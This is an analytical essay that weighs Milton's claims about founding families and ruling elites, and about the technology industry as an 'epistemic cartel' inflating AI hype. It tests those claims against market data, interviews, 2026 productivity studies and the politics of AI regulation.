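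Greer says a governing class needs a political coalition, an economic base, and institutions and customs of its own. The Establishment, a class of white Anglo-Saxon Protestants (WASPs), worked on all three. Its Republican allies gave tariff protection to small wool manufacturers as well as steel magnates, and spent tariff revenue on pensions for Union veterans. New boarding schools such as Groton gave sons too young to remember the Civil War a common upbringing. In *35 Theses on the WASPs* (2026), published by The Scholar's Stage, Greer tells today's technology elite that it is "not properly ambitious".

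In a reply published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Geoff Kabaservice argues that Greer makes this elite look too united and too successful. Companies fought one another viciously. Populists, Progressives and labor unions resisted them, and Republican presidents supported some limits on corporate power. Kabaservice prefers the establishment of the years between 1940 and 1970. The Depression had chastened its members, who grudgingly accepted higher taxes and more regulation, and many served presidents of both parties. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, a leading business group pressed for better education and more efficient government. Within a year, Congress had raised federal education funding to six times its level at the start of the decade.

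Kabaservice also notes that output per person grew much faster between 1940 and 1970 than in the previous 70 years. But a well-behaved elite was at most one of many causes of that growth. The same caution applies to Greer's argument, since American industry might have grown quickly under a less cohesive ruling class.

Greer and Kabaservice disagree about how technology leaders should deal with political parties. Greer wants them to commit to a coalition and look after its members, while Kabaservice thinks a partisan industry will invite retaliation when the other side wins. Milton takes the best examples in the 2021 essay from Kabaservice's period, but admires that generation mainly for backing founders, whereas Kabaservice admires its restraint. In both periods the elite came out of a major war, and neither Greer nor Kabaservice shows that people can create the same loyalty on purpose in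 peacetime.

### Founding families

In the 2023 essay on human capital, Milton turns from individual founders to groups of families, arguing that a ruling order often begins with several thousand families, of which a few hundred dominate. The families intermarry, make their living in similar ways and recognize common enemies. A group of that size is small enough for members to trust one another and large enough to affect the world. The states they create may outlast them, as Rome outlasted most of its original patrician families.

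The figures Milton gives count different things:

| Group | Milton's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early Rome | 200 or 300 | Patrician families |
| Athens and Sparta at their height | 20,000 to 40,000 | Male citizens |
| England after the Norman Conquest | About 8,000 | Norman landholders |
| France before the Revolution | No more than several thousand | Noble families |
| Each main American center at independence | Hundreds | Families |

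If an Athenian household had one or two adult male citizens, 40,000 citizens would mean at least 20,000 households, far above Milton's range. Milton says the numbers must have been much smaller at first, but doesn't give any. Some of Milton's figures also look wrong. Herodotus wrote that Sparta had about 8,000 men, and the historian Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret estimated that France had about 25,000 noble families on the eve of the Revolution. The weaker claim that small minorities have often founded and run large states is probably true, but it doesn't show that a few thousand families is a special number, or how many groups of that size achieved nothing.

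Milton describes the leading families of Boston, Philadelphia and Virginia gradually mingling to form a national elite. Greer's evidence in American Affairs suggests that this required a war and a national government, so the state did at least as much to create this elite as the elite did to create the state. Before the Civil War, he writes, the leading families of the main cities did not marry across state lines, and well into the 1870s more than 70 percent of Harvard's students had been born in New England.

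Milton does not call technology leaders a founding group of this kind, so applying the idea to them is an inference. They have wealth and an industry in common, but Milton's criteria also include intermarriage, children and a shared way of life, and by that standard they look more like a profession than a people. American Affairs describes an industry split into rival movements, with dozens of billionaires but no clear leaders, whose members are only beginning to think of themselves as a class.

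### A new center or a new people

In 2020 Milton wanted a capable national center working with cities and companies, and the 2021 essay ends by calling for a new center whose authorities would welcome founders. By 2023 Milton no longer regarded the modern state as a political community. Milton writes that words like "patriotism" and "democracy" give citizens a false sense of belonging to the group in charge, and advises readers to look to their kin and collaborators and find others with whom they can form a new "us".

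The change is smaller than it first appears. Milton already advised would-be founders to leave established institutions in the 2021 essay, and rejects fleeing to the countryside in the 2023 essay. Milton admires the Amish, who grew from 5,000 to 370,000 people in a century, because their farms depend on communal labor, so earning a living strengthens the community, but wants to apply that principle to an advanced society. A founding group might also eventually build a new center, as the Romans and Normans did.

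But the essays give opposite advice to a founder today, such as a technology billionaire deciding whether to spend a fortune on reforming NASA or on founding a close-knit town. According to the 2021 essay, recognition from the present authorities is valuable, and a successful founder should use it to improve the whole society. In the 2023 essay, loyalty to those authorities distracts from the interests of one's own lineage.

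The later position also conflicts with Kabaservice's account of why an establishment lasts. He thinks the American establishment kept its legitimacy because its members, at their best, put the nation's interests above those of their class and admitted talented outsiders. Milton doesn't say what a founding group would owe to people outside it. That is a serious omission, since the Normans ruled a large population that had not chosen them.

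## Does the technology industry deserve its authority? Evidence from markets and interviews

Once society accepts founders, they can confer prestige on others, and by 2023 few groups were more accepted than the technology industry. In the August 2023 Palladium essay on AI, Milton argued that the industry mostly hadn't earned this acceptance. Milton thought the industry had taught people to overrate the kind of problem it solves, and that investors were paying for that belief more than for what the tools did.

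### The "epistemic cartel"

Milton begins with a story about a friend who had sold a startup and was applying AI in a large industry outside technology. The friend had an intern watch footage and label it by hand, then called the result AI. If the stakeholders liked it, he could build the technology later.

Milton thinks this works because decades of science fiction have taught people to expect that machines will replace them, so few people look closely at how a product works. People in the industry also tend to believe that the most important problems are engineering problems. That belief can be useful, as it was in the early days of the internet, but it can also mislead the people who hold it. For example, Elon Musk automated too much of Tesla's car factory, and the robots couldn't make the small corrections to screws and fasteners that people made naturally.

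The industry also profits from this belief. A software company is well placed to sell a solution to long hospital waits if they are a software problem, but it has much less to offer if the cause is a shortage of nurses. Milton calls the industry an "epistemic cartel" because it gains by persuading others that important problems are the kind it solves. Venture capitalists benefit when ambitious young people start the sort of company that venture capitalists know how to judge. Founders benefit when clients and later investors accept the same belief, and early owners can sell to less sophisticated buyers before anyone checks whether it is true.

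"Cartel" is a loose term here. Firms in an ordinary cartel agree to keep prices high, but Milton doesn't claim that technology companies have agreed on anything. Each company has a reason to repeat the same belief because it profits from it, and nothing stops one from contradicting the others.

### How a shared belief can distort prices

Milton's economic argument starts from Friedrich Hayek, who described prices as a way of combining knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin. Share prices can work similarly when investors each bet on what they know. Milton argues that this fails when too many investors bet on the same story, because the price then reflects the story's popularity.

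Suppose, for example, that a share is worth $100, and 100 investors estimate its value independently, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of $30. High and low guesses mostly cancel, so the average will usually fall within about $3 ($30 divided by the square root of 100) of the true value. Then suppose that 60 of the investors have heard the same exciting story, which adds $50 to each of their estimates. The average rises by $30 (60 percent of $50), to about $130. With 10,000 investors, 60 percent of whom had heard the story, the random error would shrink to about 30 cents, but the average would still be about $130.

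Real markets are not simple averages, because investors who don't believe the story could bet against the share and push its price back down. Milton answers that some of them will buy instead, and quotes the investor George Soros, who said that he rushes to buy when he sees a bubble forming. Some investors do behave this way, but the argument then depends on how much money informed investors place on each side, and Milton gives no evidence about that.

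### The company cases

Two of Milton's examples concern hidden human work. The first is Duplex, a Google service that made phone calls for its users. Milton writes that people assisted with 40 percent of its calls a year after launch, but the essay's breakdown gives about 36 percent, since people started 25 percent of the calls and stepped in on 15 percent of the rest. The second is Scale AI, a San Francisco company worth $7.3 billion at the time, which supplied labeled data to clients such as OpenAI. It employed about 240,000 people, many of them in Africa and Asia, through a separate brand called Remotasks. The company said the separation protected its clients' privacy, while Milton suspects that "outsourcing services" would have excited investors less. In both cases people did work that outsiders might credit to software, but the examples don't show that investors were fooled, and Scale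 AI's clients presumably knew what they were buying.

The other two cases are Twitter and Nvidia. Musk cut about 80 percent of Twitter's staff, apparently without breaking the app, and Milton infers that the company had hired five times as many people as it needed. But an app can keep running while its owner loses advertisers or puts off maintenance, so whether it still runs is a poor measure of what the staff contributed. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI projects need, added $700 billion in market value in 2023 and traded at almost 20 times its expected revenue. A price that high could reflect either hype or a good forecast of growth.

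Milton also writes that up to 40 percent of AI companies in Europe use no machine learning and still benefit from the label. The figure comes from *The State of AI 2019* (2019), for which the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 EU countries. The firm found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition" in 1,580 of them, or about 56 percent, which it rounded to 60. The remaining companies may still have used some machine learning in a minor role, so the review doesn't show that they used none. The Quint, citing Forbes, reports that third-party websites had often applied the AI label, rather than the companies themselves, although MMC's head of research thought most of the startups would have known.

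The figure shows that the label was unreliable in 2019, but not that 40 percent of companies were pretending. MMC's finding that AI companies raised more capital than others does support Milton on the incentive. MMC also told investors to consider whether they were willing to "overpay", which one would not expect from a cartel member.

### The interviews

Milton talked to five people about AI at work. Sarah, who does post-production for films and series, said storyboard schedules had already shrunk from between three and six months to a month or less. A music producer expected AI to increase the quantity of art without improving it. An investment manager used ChatGPT for "drudgery" such as transcribing conversations. Of two lawyers at mid-size offices, one expected firms to need fewer support staff, and the other hadn't seen any sign of it yet.

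Milton concludes that people in finance and law, fields that depend on personal relationships and are further from Silicon Valley's influence, judged the tools more soberly, although their insularity probably made them miss some of the potential too. The interviews are good evidence that some experienced workers were calmer than the headlines, but not of how common that attitude was or whether it was right. At least two of the five were Milton's friends, and automation is unlikely to affect people with established careers first. The investment manager also made a drastic prediction, that his industry might end up hiring a quarter as many junior analysts, at twice the pay.

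### What the tools can do

Of Milton's claims, those about AI have held up worst. Milton wrote in Palladium in 2023 that its real value for material or social development was "far lower than the hype suggests", and that employees overestimated the risk to their jobs. Three years later Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) also reports that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), Claude was doing 26 percent of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from almost nothing in February.

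Anthropic did not define a "contribution", and 45 times as much code is unlikely to be 45 times as useful. But Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work that Claude does, unlike in Milton's examples, such as the intern labeling footage, where people did the work and software got the credit. Milton suggested thinking of AI as a reorganization of labor, with people moving into more useful roles. That description still fits, though the reorganization looks much larger than Milton seems to have expected.

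### Why organizations change more slowly

Milton's separate claim about institutions has held up better. Milton predicted that however good the tools became, institutions would keep growing and decaying, bureaucracies would keep expanding, and people would still fail to do what their employers wanted.

The best evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more changes to code but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use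 of new apps did not rise.

The researchers attribute this to weak links. People still have to review, test and release what AI writes, so their time limits how much gets finished. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other, and a very high value would mean that they were interchangeable.

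A simplified version of the model shows how tight the limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and weighted equally. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If C rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by about 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent.

This supports Milton's view that better tools don't quickly produce better organizations. It gives less support to the claim that deep learning couldn't fundamentally change them even in theory, because the study covers existing ways of working, which companies can change. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the later stages, where work piles up. An agency that needed 20 people for a job that once took 500 might have less reason to expand. AI could therefore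 change organizations in theory, although someone would still have to check that it had done what the agency wanted. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where the bureaucracies Milton describes would be easiest to find.

### Has the money been wasted?

Milton argued that hype could cause so much bad investment that AI would leave the economy worse off. Investors have become more doubtful. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), relaying a BBC story, describes worries in late October about whether the spending would pay off. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value, according to the Reuters story in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in* (2026). Nvidia fell 9 percent that day.

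This selloff may not be the bubble bursting, since prices can fall for reasons unrelated to waste. Reuters' explanations include higher interest rates, trouble raising money, and fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, points out that voters had rejected data centers two days earlier. Investors may lose money on a data center that local voters block, even if people would have found it useful.

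A rise in interest rates can lower a project's price even if the project hasn't changed. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent and about $46 at 8 percent, which is about a quarter less. Milton's own theory also gives reason for caution about falling prices, because if hype makes rising prices unreliable, panic can do the same to falling ones.

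Sales are better evidence, and they suggest that customers do want the products. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but would have made a profit without about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, warns that the company has enormous infrastructure commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet, and that its large customers may not stay. Those customers could also be following fashion, as Milton says companies did when they all decided they needed an app.

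To show that the investment is wasteful, Milton would need to compare what it eventually produces with what the same money could have produced elsewhere, which nobody can do yet. The new apps that hardly anyone uses are a small sign of the problem Milton had in mind, though an app written with AI's help may not have cost much.

### Does the story serve the industry?

Milton's claim that technology companies profit from exaggeration has better support. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in December 2023 that the venture capital business model requires hype. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* builds on her remark. A young company has few profits, so its value depends mainly on what investors think it will become.

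The industry's behavior in 2026 is harder to explain this way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another in September, even if it slowed their growth. The Nasdaq fell 147 points the following Monday, which *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026) connects to the announcements. The drop was less than one percent, but a marketing campaign would be expected to raise share prices.

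A defender of Milton could reply that a warning about AI's power also advertises it and keeps the industry's product at the center of public attention. That may be partly true, but if both boasts and warnings count as hype, nothing the industry says about AI's power could count against the theory. A fairer test would be whether technology leaders ever say that an important problem has little to do with technology, and whether they put money behind that view.

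### From public attention to political power

The public's attention gave these leaders little control over policy. Washington was slow to act on the September warnings, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By late October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI company leaders as a political liability, Curi reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026).

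The companies kept asking for strict limits. VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for them on the same day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of the column.

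David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets regulators to serve its interests, often by hindering its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that he made a similar charge in August. His worry is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the largest AI companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while startups would struggle.

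But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own next model, which is an odd thing for a company to lobby for unless it expects its rivals to suffer more. Sacks's charge would look weak if a law exempted small developers and had officials design the tests, but strong if the big companies helped to write tests that only they could afford to pass.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that Sacks and others on the White House AI team also came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests, and that Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it said it feared. On this question, at least, the technology elite looks more like quarreling factions than a cartel.

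Silicon Valley firms also put more than $100 million into campaign groups promoting AI before the 2026 midterms, according to a Gizmodo report citing the Wall Street Journal. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies getting into political spending. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did badly and that groups favoring AI safety did well, though AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

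The election suggests that wealth and fame don't easily turn into votes. But one election isn't enough to measure the industry's influence, since a company can lose at the polls and still have power because the government depends on its computer systems. Transformer also said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. The companies may therefore get the regulation they asked for from politicians who owe them very little.

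### The power of tools that work

Some critics of the industry think exposing hype is a distraction. Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that what matters is who uses AI and for what. The US State Department, for example, has used it to search social media for visa holders whose opinions the government dislikes. The software will flag some of the wrong people, but that may make it more effective at frightening everyone else into silence. Similarly, an employer can use the threat of replacement to hold down wages even if the AI is mediocre. The article gives no wage data, so its claim about wages is a prediction.

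Milton partly anticipates the objection by insisting that "a tool is what it does", whatever people imagine about it. The investment manager's suggestion that firms might blame AI for job cuts they already wanted also illustrates how AI can be useful to the powerful whether or not it works. But Milton mainly asks whether AI is worth what investors pay for it, which matters much less to someone who might lose a visa or a job.

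The objection has become stronger as the tools have improved. If Claude can do a quarter of the work of building its successor, showing that its makers exaggerate won't settle who should decide how people use it. A company can deserve its reputation for building such tools without having any special right to decide how people use them.
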